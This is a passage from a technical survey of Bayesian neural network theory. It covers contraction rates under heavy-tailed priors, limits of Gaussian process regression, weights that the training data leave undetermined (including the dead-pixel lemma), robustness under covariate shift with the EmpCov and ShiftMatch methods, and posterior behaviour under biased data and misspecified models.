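
σ = exp(−(log n)^(2(1+δ)))

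where δ is any positive number. At n = 10,000 this scale is below 10^(−36), so nearly all weights are negligible under the prior. The heavy tails still allow a few to be large. For a Cauchy distribution with scale 10^(−36), the probability that a weight exceeds 1 in absolute value is about 6 × 10^(−37), and its negative logarithm is only 83. For a Gaussian with the same scale, the negative logarithm would be about 5 × 10⁷¹. The theorem can afford a cost of 83 for each important weight, because this cost grows only as a power of log n and so adds only logarithmic factors to the rate.

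The resulting posterior contracts at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth functions and compositions of smooth functions, and the user doesn't need to know the smoothness or the composition. In the ten-input example, the same prior achieves an exponent of about 0.29 if f₀ is only smooth and 0.8 if it has the one-dimensional structure. However, the squared-error result assumes a known bound on f₀, so that predictions outside it can be cut off.

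The main theorem concerns a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a fixed power below 1 and so gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. Tempering is mostly a technical convenience, since the proof then needs only the condition on prior mass. Castillo and Egels also prove the result for the ordinary posterior, but with a special prior on the noise variance. They conjecture that this extra prior is unnecessary.

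Their result also partly addresses the fifth premise, accurate inference. Variational inference with independent weights reaches the same rate if the approximating distributions have the same heavy-tailed shape and finite variance, which excludes the Cauchy. So ignoring correlations between weights need not slow the learning of the function. But the theorem assumes the optimiser finds the best approximation in the family, and it does not guarantee that the reported uncertainty is right.

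Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, examine how heavy the tails need to be. They use densities proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p), which are Gaussian for p = 2, Laplace for p = 1 and heavier-tailed for smaller p. Their simplest model is an infinite series of waves with an independent prior on each coefficient, as in Castillo's earlier example. Let the k-th coefficient have prior scale k^(−1/2−a). If a > β, the prior expects a smoother function than the true one, and the error falls as

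εₙ = n^(−β/(2β + 1 + p(a − β)))

With β = 1 and a = 2, the squared error falls as n^(−0.4) under the Gaussian, n^(−0.5) under the Laplace and n^(−0.57) at p = 1/2. As p approaches zero, the exponent approaches the optimal 0.67. The hundredth coefficient of the true function can be 100 times its prior scale, which lowers the log prior density by 5,000 under the Gaussian, 100 under the Laplace and 20 at p = 1/2. The differences in rate are not artefacts of loose bounds, because Agapiou and colleagues prove that the rate cannot be improved for p ≤ 1, and earlier work showed the same for the Gaussian. The prior's influence on each coefficient fades as n grows, but its wrong assumption about smoothness slows learning at every n.

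They also study a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. The units switch on at fixed grid points, and only the outgoing weights and a constant are random. With about n hidden units, a weight scale that shrinks as a power of n, and p = 2/log n, the tempered posterior nearly reaches the minimax rate for every β up to 2.

In simulations with such networks, they averaged the error of the posterior mean over 100 data sets. The target had smoothness 1. The first four rows below use about √n hidden units and a weight scale that can be set without knowing that smoothness.

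| Weight prior | Error at n = 400 | Error at n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (p = 2) | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| Laplace (p = 1) | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| p = 1/4 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| p decreasing with n, n hidden units | 0.068 | 0.027 |

Under the Gaussian prior, ten times as much data did not reduce the error, which at n = 4,000 was about two thirds the size of the target function. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Gaussian, because the weight scale also shrank as n grew, and a Gaussian depends much more on the right scale. With a scale chosen using the true smoothness, the Gaussian's error fell from 0.290 to 0.211. At p = 1/4 the error fell from 0.066 to 0.041, so the heavier-tailed prior still did much better.

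Depth may give Gaussian networks some of the same advantage. In a network with Gaussian weights, a unit in layer L has roughly the tails of the density with p = 2/L, so p = 2/log n corresponds to a depth of log n. Agapiou and colleagues offer this only as an informal analogy, because it ignores the dependence between units. They know of no contraction theorem for Gaussian networks that are larger than the ideal size.

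### What Gaussian processes cannot learn efficiently

There is, however, a negative result for the infinitely wide limit. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, consider functions of the form h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)), where all the component functions are bounded and change at a bounded rate. The minimax error is n^(−1/3), up to logarithms. They prove that no Gaussian process prior with mean zero can guarantee an error that falls faster than

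n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d))

For d ≥ 3 this is slower than the minimax rate. With ten inputs, halving the error takes at least 12.7 times as much data, compared with 8 times at the minimax rate. For Gaussian processes built from wavelets, a standard family of localised waves, the error falls no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)), so halving it with ten inputs takes at least 4,096 times as much data.

The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian process's posterior mean shrinks each observed coefficient by a factor fixed in advance, nλ/(nλ + 1), where λ is the coefficient's prior variance. Giordano and colleagues divide the input space into many cells and let the true function be a small bump in one of them. Each bump has the required compositional form.

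Suppose there are 1,000 cells and n = 10,000, so each coefficient has noise variance 0.0001. Suppose also that the true coefficient is 0.1 in one cell and zero elsewhere. Since the user does not know which cell, the best fixed choice is to multiply all 1,000 coefficients by the same factor, about 0.09. The expected squared error is then 0.0091, hardly better than the 0.01 from predicting zero everywhere. But the nonzero coefficient is ten times the noise standard deviation, so a method that kept only the largest coefficient would have an error of about 0.0001. A heavy-tailed prior behaves more like this method, because it shrinks small coefficients strongly and large ones very little.

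The slow rate also affects uncertainty estimates for the whole function. The posterior is either much wider than necessary or too narrow to cover the true function.

The theorem applies to the infinite-width limit of a network with independent Gaussian weights, which is a Gaussian process with mean zero. The bound holds for every kernel, even one that changes with n, so no choice of depth, activation function or weight variances avoids it. The implication for finite networks is less certain. A very wide network should behave much like its limit at a given n, but one whose width grows slowly with the data may still learn features that the limit cannot. Kong and Kim's result does not conflict with the bound, because their networks have a limited width and a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can also learn general smooth functions at the optimal rate.

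Giordano and colleagues point out that deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one random function into the next, can reach the minimax rate with a carefully calibrated prior. The bound also does not cover the mixtures of Gaussian processes that Apollonio and colleagues study.

### When predictions do not concentrate

All these theorems keep the number of inputs fixed. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) let the numbers of inputs d, hidden units H and observations n grow in proportion. They use ReLU networks with one hidden layer, put Gaussian priors on the outgoing weights, and restrict the incoming weights to a finite list of candidate settings. The exact posterior predictive is then a weighted average of Gaussians, one for each candidate, so the results do not depend on a sampler.

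Fisher and Marzouk's first prior is a list of 200,000 random draws from a Gaussian. They tried 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, with n/d and H/d each between 0.5 and 2. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably to the prediction. With more inputs and n close to H, often only one did. The predictions generally became more certain as n grew, but they suspect this was an artefact, because even 200,000 draws cover very little of a large weight space.

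For the second prior, Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates that fit the training outputs equally well, and at least as well as the best random draws. With n/d = 0.7, these candidates often gave clearly different predictions at new inputs. When the ratio of hidden units to observations was fixed, the predictions became more spread out as n, H and d grew together. They conclude that the prior's influence on large Bayesian networks may never disappear completely.

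The experiment shows that many different functions can fit the data, but not that a Gaussian prior gives them much probability. Fisher and Marzouk used the training outputs to construct the candidates, so a user could not choose the second prior beforehand. Because the candidates have equal prior probability and equal likelihood, the data cannot favour any of them. The individual weights looked like Gaussian draws with a slightly larger variance, but the comparison ignored correlations between weights.

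The growing number of inputs also matters. One of their networks has 100 inputs, 170 hidden units and 17,170 weights, but only 70 observations. For β = 2, the minimax formula gives 70^(−4/104) = 0.85, ignoring constants, which approaches 1 as n and d grow in proportion. No method could learn every smooth function under these conditions, so the prior is not necessarily the cause of the failure to concentrate. A prior could help only if the true function had further structure that the prior favoured.

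### Distance from networks in use

The contraction theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and their constants and logarithmic factors can be enormous. In the approximation theorem behind Polson and Ročková's result, the number of non-zero weights allowed per layer is 94d²(β + 1)^(2d) times N, a width parameter that grows with n. For β = 2 and d = 10, this multiplier is about 3 × 10¹³. Their bound on the squared error also contains more than two factors of log n. Even without the other constants, n^(−0.29)(log n)² does not fall below 1 until n reaches about two billion. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

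The networks also differ from those that engineers train. They are fully connected, with one output and Gaussian noise, whereas image classifiers are usually convolutional networks or transformers. Their depth grows only about as fast as log n, because small errors in the weights can grow exponentially through the layers, and current proofs cannot bound these errors in very deep networks. Castillo and Egels did not test their prior in simulations, and they expect sampling from the full posterior to become intractable for very large networks. The simulations by Agapiou and colleagues used a single input and at most 4,000 hidden units.

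These guarantees still depend on the third premise, informative inputs. Polson and Ročková measure the error at the training inputs, and Castillo and Egels average it over the distribution that generated those inputs, so neither result covers other kinds of input.

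## Weights that the training data leave undetermined

In most large networks, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training output. The data carry no information about these combinations, so they keep their prior distribution however large n becomes. This is often harmless, because changing them does not change the function for any input. But a combination can have no effect on the training outputs and still have a large effect on the outputs for other inputs. If the user applies the network to those inputs, its predictions depend on the prior. This violates the third premise of the standard argument, that the training inputs determine the function wherever the user will apply it.

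### Redundant weights in a linear network

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, begin with a harmless case that is simple enough to calculate. The network has one input, one output and M hidden units without a nonlinearity. If unit m has incoming weight aₘ and outgoing weight bₘ, then

f(x; w) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) x

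The slope β fully specifies the function, but the network has 2M weights. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². Unlimited data determine only β, so the posterior becomes the prior restricted to weights whose products add up to β.

Flipping the signs of aₘ and bₘ together changes neither the function nor the prior density, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero. All M units have the same distribution, so each product aₘbₘ has a posterior mean of β/M, which is also the covariance of aₘ and bₘ because their means are zero. As M grows, the variance of each weight tends to its prior value, τ².

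Suppose the true slope is 3 and τ = 1. With two hidden units, each weight has a posterior variance of 2 and a covariance of 1.5 with its partner. With 100 units, the variance is 0.99 and the covariance is 0.03, so a plot of any one pair would look almost exactly like the prior, even though the network has learned the slope perfectly. The slope is the sum of 100 products of paired weights. These products are independent under the prior, which gives the slope a standard deviation of 10, but the posterior fixes the slope at 3, the sum of the 100 covariances. Weights that look like draws from the prior are therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn from its data.

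### Splitting a hidden unit

ReLU networks with one hidden layer have a similar redundancy. A hidden unit with p incoming weights u and outgoing weight v contributes v max(0, u·x) to the output. We can replace it with k copies and multiply all the weights of copy m by √cₘ, where the shares c₁, …, c_k are not negative and add up to one. Because √cₘ multiplies both the incoming and the outgoing weights, copy m contributes cₘ times as much as the original unit, and the copies together compute the same function. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so every split has the same Gaussian prior density as well as the same fit to the data.

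Kobialka and colleagues derive how the shares vary near the weight settings that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution for fractions that add up to one, with every parameter equal to (p + 1)/2. For two copies, each share averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for p = 5 inputs and 0.05 for 99 inputs. The standard deviation falls because there is more room in weight space around an even split when each unit has more weights. The derivation fixes in advance which copies belong to which original unit and relies on regularity assumptions that the researchers do not verify for particular networks.

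It also covers only part of the posterior. The settings with the smallest sum of squares have the highest prior density, but most of the probability may lie elsewhere, just as a Gaussian in many dimensions has little probability near its peak. In the linear network with 100 units and a slope of 3, the smallest possible sum of squares is 6, while the posterior average is about 198.

In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) tested the Dirichlet result by sampling. The data came from a ReLU network with five inputs and five hidden units. Rügamer fitted Bayesian networks with up to 40 hidden units to datasets of 64 to 16,384 observations, and the shares in the sampled networks closely matched the predicted distribution. However, each sampling chain started from a MAP estimate, which has a small sum of squares, so the chains may not have explored the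 rest of the posterior.

Rügamer's main subject is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data should remove. When the Bayesian network had exactly five hidden units, its predictions converged to the truth as n grew, but the total variance of its weights stayed constant because reordering the five units gives 120 equivalent weight settings, and different chains ended up at different ones. The variance around any one of these settings vanished. With spare hidden units, some variance remains even around a single setting, because the shares can still change.

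This variance does not harm predictions, but it can cause errors in methods that use the weights directly. In continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn, some methods estimate how important each weight is to the earlier tasks and limit how much the important weights can change. Rügamer found that redundancy distorted these estimates and made the limits too strict. Correcting for the redundancy helped the network adapt to new tasks.

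### Deeper networks

For deep ReLU networks without additive constants, Kobialka and colleagues prove a result that concerns the whole posterior. Let layer l have d_l weights, with a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance τ², and write ‖W_l‖² for the sum of their squares. Then the quantity

E‖W_l‖²/τ² − d_l

has the same value in every layer, where E is the posterior average. (Under the prior it is zero.) The proof rests on the fact that making all the weights of one layer 1% larger has the same effect on the output whichever layer one chooses.

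So the data change the total squared weight by the same amount in each layer, regardless of its size. Suppose the total rises by 500τ². In a final layer of 1,000 weights, the average squared weight then rises from τ² to 1.5τ². In a middle layer of 100,000 weights, it rises only to 1.005τ², so on average the weights in large layers hardly move away from the prior.

The researchers' sampling experiments are consistent with this. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 separate chains for a network with four hidden layers and a data set of 1,503 aerofoil measurements. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or a much narrower spread. The weights were also correlated in complicated ways, which shows that the sampled networks had learned from the data. Kobialka and colleagues contrast this with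 variational inference, which can ignore the data in wide networks, according to earlier studies.

They also give an approximate argument that applies to any architecture. They treat the network's outputs on the n training examples as linear functions of the weights near a weight vector that fits well. A direction in weight space that changes none of these outputs then has posterior variance τ², the same as under the prior. If the network has d weights and one output, there are at least d − n such directions. This calculation involves only the training inputs, so some of these directions may change the function on other inputs, while others may leave it unchanged everywhere, as splitting a unit does.

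### The dead-pixel lemma

Every digit in MNIST has black corners. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, use this example to show how a weight can keep its prior exactly and still damage predictions. In a fully connected network, unit j of the first hidden layer computes

zⱼ = φ(x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + … + bⱼ)

Suppose that the input xᵢ is zero in every training example. The product xᵢwᵢⱼ is then always zero, and wᵢⱼ drops out of the likelihood. Write w₋ for all the other weights, and assume that wᵢⱼ is independent of them under the prior. Bayes' rule gives

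p(w | D) = p(D | w₋) p(w₋) p(wᵢⱼ) / p(D) = p(w₋ | D) p(wᵢⱼ)

The posterior distribution of wᵢⱼ is therefore the same as its prior for any number n of training digits with black corners.

If a corner pixel is not black in a test image, each sampled network multiplies its value by a random weight. Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ = 0.1 for MNIST. With this prior, if noise with a standard deviation of 3 reaches 100 pixels that were always zero in training, each first-layer unit receives a random addition with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3.

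In a linear model, these additions have mean zero, so averaging over the posterior would remove them from the mean prediction. Only the reported uncertainty would grow, as it should for an unfamiliar input. But a ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, so the additions do not cancel. A unit that would otherwise have received −1 and output zero now has an average output of 0.76. Izmailov and colleagues also show that if the other weights are bounded, then as the pixel gets brighter, the class a sampled network chooses generally ends up depending only on its random weights, not on the digit.

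The MAP estimate avoids the problem because wᵢⱼ affects the posterior density only through the factor p(wᵢⱼ). With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate sets the weight to zero, so the network ignores the pixel. During training, weight decay shrinks the weight toward zero, and the data contribute no gradient to oppose it. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were also fairly robust if their initial weights were small.

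Here the peak of the Gaussian happens to encode a sensible assumption, that an input which never varied in training is irrelevant.

### Any linear dependence among the inputs

An input that is always zero is easy to find and delete. But the same problem arises whenever the training inputs all satisfy some linear equation. Suppose that two of a network's inputs are readings from thermometers that always agreed in training. For each hidden unit, the data can then only provide information about the sum of the two weights, w₁ + w₂, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior. If the first thermometer now reads 20 while the second has failed and reads 0, the unit receives

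20w₁ = 10(w₁ + w₂) + 10(w₁ − w₂)

The first term is what it would receive if both thermometers read 10. The second is random, with a standard deviation of about 14τ. The MAP estimate has w₁ = w₂, so its prediction is the same as if both readings were 10. This prediction is also wrong, but it is stable and within the usual range.

The general proof reduces every such case to the dead-pixel lemma. Rotation leaves an isotropic Gaussian prior unchanged, so one can rotate the axes of the input space until the linear equation makes one of the new coordinates constant. If that constant is not zero, the unit's additive constant bⱼ can absorb it, since bⱼ acts as the weight of an extra input that always equals one. One combination of the weights then multiplies zero in every training example, so it keeps its prior.

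Exact dependence is the extreme case of low variance. In Bayesian linear regression, the prior's weight in the estimate along an input direction with variance v is

σ²/(σ² + nτ²v)

which is the earlier formula for one unknown mean with v added. Let σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set. The prior's weight is then 0.2% if v = 1, but 99.9% if v is one in a million, and it would take 100 million examples to bring the latter down to 50%. If v = 0, it stays at 100% for every n.

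Izmailov and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on MNIST. The posterior distribution of the first-layer weights almost exactly matched the prior along the directions in which the images vary least, whereas the MAP weights were close to zero there. When the researchers added noise to the test images along the 50 directions of lowest variance, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell, while the MAP network's barely changed. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of highest variance.

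Convolutional networks need a slightly different analysis, because no weight in a filter is tied to a particular corner pixel. The relevant dependence is among pixels within a patch, the small square that a filter covers at one time. Shifting a digit sideways barely changes its patches, and convolutional Bayesian networks handled shifted digits well. Their performance fell sharply when random noise was added, which breaks the dependence within patches.

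### Accuracy on changed inputs

These are all examples of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and use while the input-output relation stays the same. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to approximate the posterior, so a cruder approximation cannot explain their results.

One of their examples comes from an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. On clean test images, the HMC network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate. On heavily pixelated images, which people can still recognise, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

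The rest of the study used smaller networks because HMC takes so much computation. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST. The last column is for variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

| Test images | MAP | HMC | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
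| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

Each HMC result comes from about 100 samples from a single chain. This seems to be enough, since 1,200 samples gave an accuracy of 23.4% on images with changed brightness.

Some of the gaps were larger for convolutional networks. When the digits were brighter or covered in artificial fog, a Bayesian network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks trained on MNIST were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP estimate. However, a Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10 did better than the MAP estimate on STL-10, another collection of photographs, but worse than the ensemble.

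Variational inference was more robust than HMC in every changed condition in the table, although it approximates the posterior less closely. The thermometer example shows why. The data determine w₁ + w₂ precisely, and the sum of two independent Gaussians is narrow only if both are narrow, which makes their difference narrow too. This doesn't help with a pixel that is always black, because an independent Gaussian can match the prior of a single weight exactly. Ensembles are robust because they average MAP estimates. Approximate Bayesian methods have performed well under covariate shift, evidently in part because they depart from the exact posterior.

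A small training set can cause the same problem without covariate shift, because a few images leave many directions unexplored. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4% on ordinary test digits and the MAP estimate scored 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both scored about 90%. More data of the same kind solved the problem for ordinary test digits, as the standard argument predicts, but it cannot solve the problem for corruptions that never occur in the training data.

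### Spurious correlations

Covariate shift can also remove a predictive signal that was present in training. In Shift-MNIST, ten pixels indicate the correct class of every training image but are uninformative on the test images. These pixels vary in the training data, so the data do constrain their weights and the dead-pixel lemma does not apply.

On this task, the Bayesian networks with Gaussian priors did better than the MAP estimate. The fully connected Bayesian network scored 90.8%, compared with 88.7% for MAP, and the convolutional one scored 64.3%, compared with 48.6%, though a convolutional ensemble reached 73.0%. The digit's shape and the ten pixels explain the training labels equally well, so the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias. Izmailov and colleagues leave a closer analysis to later work.

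### Why other standard priors do not help

The lemma holds for any prior under which the weight is independent of the others. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace or Student distribution only draws the random weight from a distribution with heavier tails. Izmailov and colleagues tried several families of priors at various widths, and all did poorly under Gaussian noise, changed brightness and fog. But Student priors matched or beat the MAP estimate on rotated, sheared, shifted or rescaled digits.

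They also tried cold posteriors, which sharpen the posterior using a temperature T below 1. With a Gaussian prior, this multiplies the standard deviation of an undetermined weight by √T, so T = 0.01 typically makes the weight ten times smaller. Accuracy improved on noisy images but fell on images with changed brightness or added stripes, and the average over all corruptions hardly changed.

*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) likewise notes that Laplace and Student priors leave the problem unsolved, and uses spike-and-slab priors instead. These should reduce the damage, but the lemma still applies to them. If the prior sets a dead weight to zero with a fixed probability of 90%, the weight is zero in 90% of posterior samples and drawn from the slab in the rest, so the variance of the disturbance is a tenth of what the slab alone would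 produce.

### The EmpCov prior

Since the posterior repeats the prior along undetermined directions, the natural remedy is to choose a better prior for those directions. Izmailov and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior (short for "empirical covariance") for the weights entering each unit of the first layer:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The weights have prior variance αv + ε along a direction in which the inputs have variance v. If the inputs never vary in a direction, the prior variance is just ε, so the weights in that direction stay close to zero in every posterior sample. For the thermometers, this prior lets w₁ + w₂ vary freely but keeps w₁ − w₂ very small. For a convolutional network, Σ is the covariance of the patches. The prior depends on the training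 inputs but not on their labels. The other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

EmpCov made fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 more robust to most corruptions, and about as robust as ensembles. For convolutional networks on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. The weight prior clearly improved predictions here, and the benefit need not fade as n grows, because more training data of the same kind would never determine the weights concerned.

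EmpCov corrects only some of the failures. It hardly helped convolutional networks on MNIST images with changed brightness or fog, and it made them slightly worse on images with stripes. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than the MAP estimate. On Shift-MNIST, EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because the misleading pixels vary a lot in the training data and the prior therefore allows large weights on them.

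Izmailov and colleagues traced the failures on brightness and fog to a different cause. Both corruptions change the average pixel value. If every pixel increases by c, the output of a convolutional filter changes everywhere by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If that change is large and negative, the ReLU that follows outputs zero across the whole image. The researchers therefore multiplied the usual Gaussian prior by a Laplace prior on the sum of each first-layer filter's weights, which keeps the sum near zero. The resulting networks matched or beat the MAP estimate on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter. Unlike EmpCov, this prior did not help with Gaussian noise.

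EmpCov also assumes that directions of low variance are unimportant, which need not be true. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits on many kinds of wallpaper. The wallpaper might account for most of the variation between images, and EmpCov would then restrict the weights that detect digits more than those that detect wallpaper. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's g-prior, an older prior for regression, does the reverse, because its covariance is proportional to Σ⁻¹ and so it allows larger weights in directions where the inputs vary less. They suspect that the g-prior is better when informative inputs have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, in which low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

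### Later approaches

Wang and Aitchison show that EmpCov is equivalent to a change in the network. Ignore ε, set α = 1 and write w = Σ^(1/2)u, where u has an isotropic Gaussian prior. Then

w·x = u·(Σ^(1/2)x)

An ordinary prior therefore gives the same distribution over functions if the network first multiplies its inputs by Σ^(1/2), which shrinks them along directions that varied little in training. So the same assumption can go into either the prior or the likelihood.

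Wang and Aitchison found EmpCov's results disappointing because it only matched ensembles. EmpCov also acts only on the first layer, but undetermined weights can occur deeper in the network. For instance, if a hidden unit outputs zero for every training input, the data do not constrain its outgoing weights, and a corrupted image might activate it. Wang and Aitchison's alternative, ShiftMatch, transforms the features of a batch of test images at every layer so that their mean and covariance match those of the training images' features. The transformation leaves the training images' features unchanged, so the posterior stays the same, and they could reuse HMC samples from an earlier study without retraining.

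On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ShiftMatch improved the accuracy of HMC by 24.6 percentage points and that of ensembles by 12.4, which left the two about equal. ShiftMatch improved accuracy more than EmpCov did, without changing the weight prior. The comparison is not quite fair, since ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with the same corruption and EmpCov uses no test images.

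HMC's random weights may help to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Wang and Aitchison tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could distinguish its images from those of SVHN. The probability that a network was less confident about a randomly chosen SVHN image than about a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image was 0.87 for HMC without ShiftMatch and 0.79 for an ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues accept that uncertainty should grow far from the data, but they argue that a good model should not become highly uncertain about an image that is only slightly noisy and still easy to recognise.

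Exact inference can outperform other methods outside the training data. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) removed regions of the input space from the training data and tested networks there. HMC with ReLU activations was the most accurate method but required the most computation. With a different activation function, HMC had much larger errors in wide networks. These results do not contradict those on corrupted images, because removing a region need not break any linear dependence among the inputs. They show that the architecture affects how a Bayesian network extrapolates, even when the inference method is the same.

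*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior over the weights depend on the new input, so that the predictive distribution becomes more uncertain for inputs that would have been unlikely in training. This is meant to show where the network has learned little from the training data, but it does not by itself make the prediction more accurate.

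## Biased data and misspecified models

Even if the training inputs cover every case of interest, the recorded outputs may be systematically wrong, or the network may be unable to express the true relation. The fourth premise of the standard argument rules out both faults.

### A prior centred on the truth

A prior has the best chance of correcting biased data if its centre is exactly right. Suppose that an unknown quantity has the true value θ*, that every measurement reads too high by b, and that the noise has variance σ². With a Gaussian prior of mean θ* and variance τ², the posterior mean, averaged over the noise, is

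θ* + b × nτ²/(nτ² + σ²)

For σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the prior removes half of the shift at n = 100 but only 1% at n = 10,000. If b = 0.5, the average error grows from 0.25 to 0.495, while the posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.07 to 0.01. At n = 10,000, the estimate is therefore about 50 posterior standard deviations from the true value.

This prior has the same effect as σ²/τ² = 100 imaginary measurements at θ*. Removing half of the shift at every sample size would take one imaginary measurement for each real one, so τ² would have to equal σ²/n, which gives τ = 0.1 at n = 100 and τ = 0.01 at n = 10,000. Removing 90% of the shift would take nine imaginary measurements for each real one. A prior that narrows as n grows no longer expresses what the user knew beforehand, because collecting more data does not make that knowledge more precise.

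A prior that tightens as n grows also causes lasting error if its centre is wrong. If the prior mean is θ* + e and τ² = σ²/n, the average error is (b + e)/2 at every n, where b is the bias in the data. With b = 0.5 and e = 0.8, the error is 0.65, which is worse than the 0.5 from using the biased data alone. If the measurements were unbiased, the error would stay at 0.4 at every n, whereas with τ fixed at 0.1 it would fall to 0.008 by n = 10,000. Weight decay with a fixed penalty on the average loss tightens the prior in the same way, but around zero.

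### Putting the shift into the model

A user who suspects a shift can include it in the model as a second unknown:

y = θ + b + noise

Both θ and b now get a prior. The likelihood depends only on their sum, so unlimited data determine θ + b and nothing else. Suppose that the priors are Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 for θ and 0.5 for b, and that the sum turns out to be 1. Every pair with b = 1 − θ fits equally well, and the posterior density along this line is proportional to

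exp(−½[θ² + (1 − θ)²/0.25])

This is a Gaussian in θ with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.45. The priors alone determine that 0.8 of the observed value is attributed to θ and 0.2 to the shift. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05 for b, the mean of θ would be almost 1, and with a standard deviation of 2 it would be 0.2. Users who start from these different priors will still disagree however many measurements they share.

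The prior on b has a permanent effect, but the gain in accuracy is modest. If θ and b vary as their priors describe, ignoring the shift gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and the model with b reduces it to 0.2. The main advantage of including b is that the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.45, whereas without b the posterior concentrates on a wrong value.

Outside data can separate θ from b. Researchers can estimate b by measuring a reference object of known value with the same instrument, or they can measure θ with an instrument known to be unbiased. With σ = 1, a hundred readings of either kind reduce the standard deviation of θ from 0.45 to 0.10, while another million ordinary readings would leave it at 0.45.

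Wrong labels cause the same problem in classification. Suppose a labeller swaps "cat" and "dog" with probability r, and a fraction p of photographs of a certain kind show cats. The fraction labelled "cat" is then r + (1 − 2r)p. If this fraction is 0.74, p could be 0.74 with r = 0, or 0.9 with r = 0.2, and more labels from the same source can't distinguish between the two. An expert can distinguish between them by checking a random sample of the labels. Assumptions about the function can also help. If the user knows that some photographs show unmistakable cats, the fraction of those labelled "cat" is 1 − r, which gives r.

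Selection is another source of bias. Suppose a quantity follows a standard Gaussian, but the data set contains only positive values. Their average is 0.80, and if a model ignores the selection, its estimate of the mean converges to that value instead of zero. Dividing each observation's likelihood by the probability of being selected, which depends on the unknown mean, removes the error. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies this idea to models whose likelihood is hard to write down. The method simulates populations, applies a selection rule to each, and trains a neural network to infer the parameters from the selected data. It can cover several selection rules at once, but the user has to supply them.

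### The closest available distribution

A model may leave out the shift, or be unable to express the true relation for some other reason. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior then concentrates around the distribution in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one.

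As in a correctly specified model, differences in divergence outweigh any fixed difference in prior density as data accumulate. The posterior therefore concentrates on the distribution with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is not zero.

The closest distribution depends on the training inputs. For instance, the line fitted earlier to y = x² is flat when the inputs lie between −1 and 1, but becomes x − 1/6 when they lie between 0 and 1. A user can therefore change the limit by collecting different inputs, but not by choosing a different positive prior over slopes and intercepts.

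The theorem mainly requires that the prior give enough probability to a shrinking neighbourhood of the closest distribution and that the model not be too rich. The first requirement is the prior-mass condition from the theory of contraction rates, with the closest distribution in place of the truth. For models with a fixed number of parameters and a sufficiently regular likelihood, any prior density with positive upper and lower bounds gives convergence at the usual rate of 1/√n. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which prior probability near the closest distribution is not enough by itself, so the claim that any positive prior suffices needs these further conditions.

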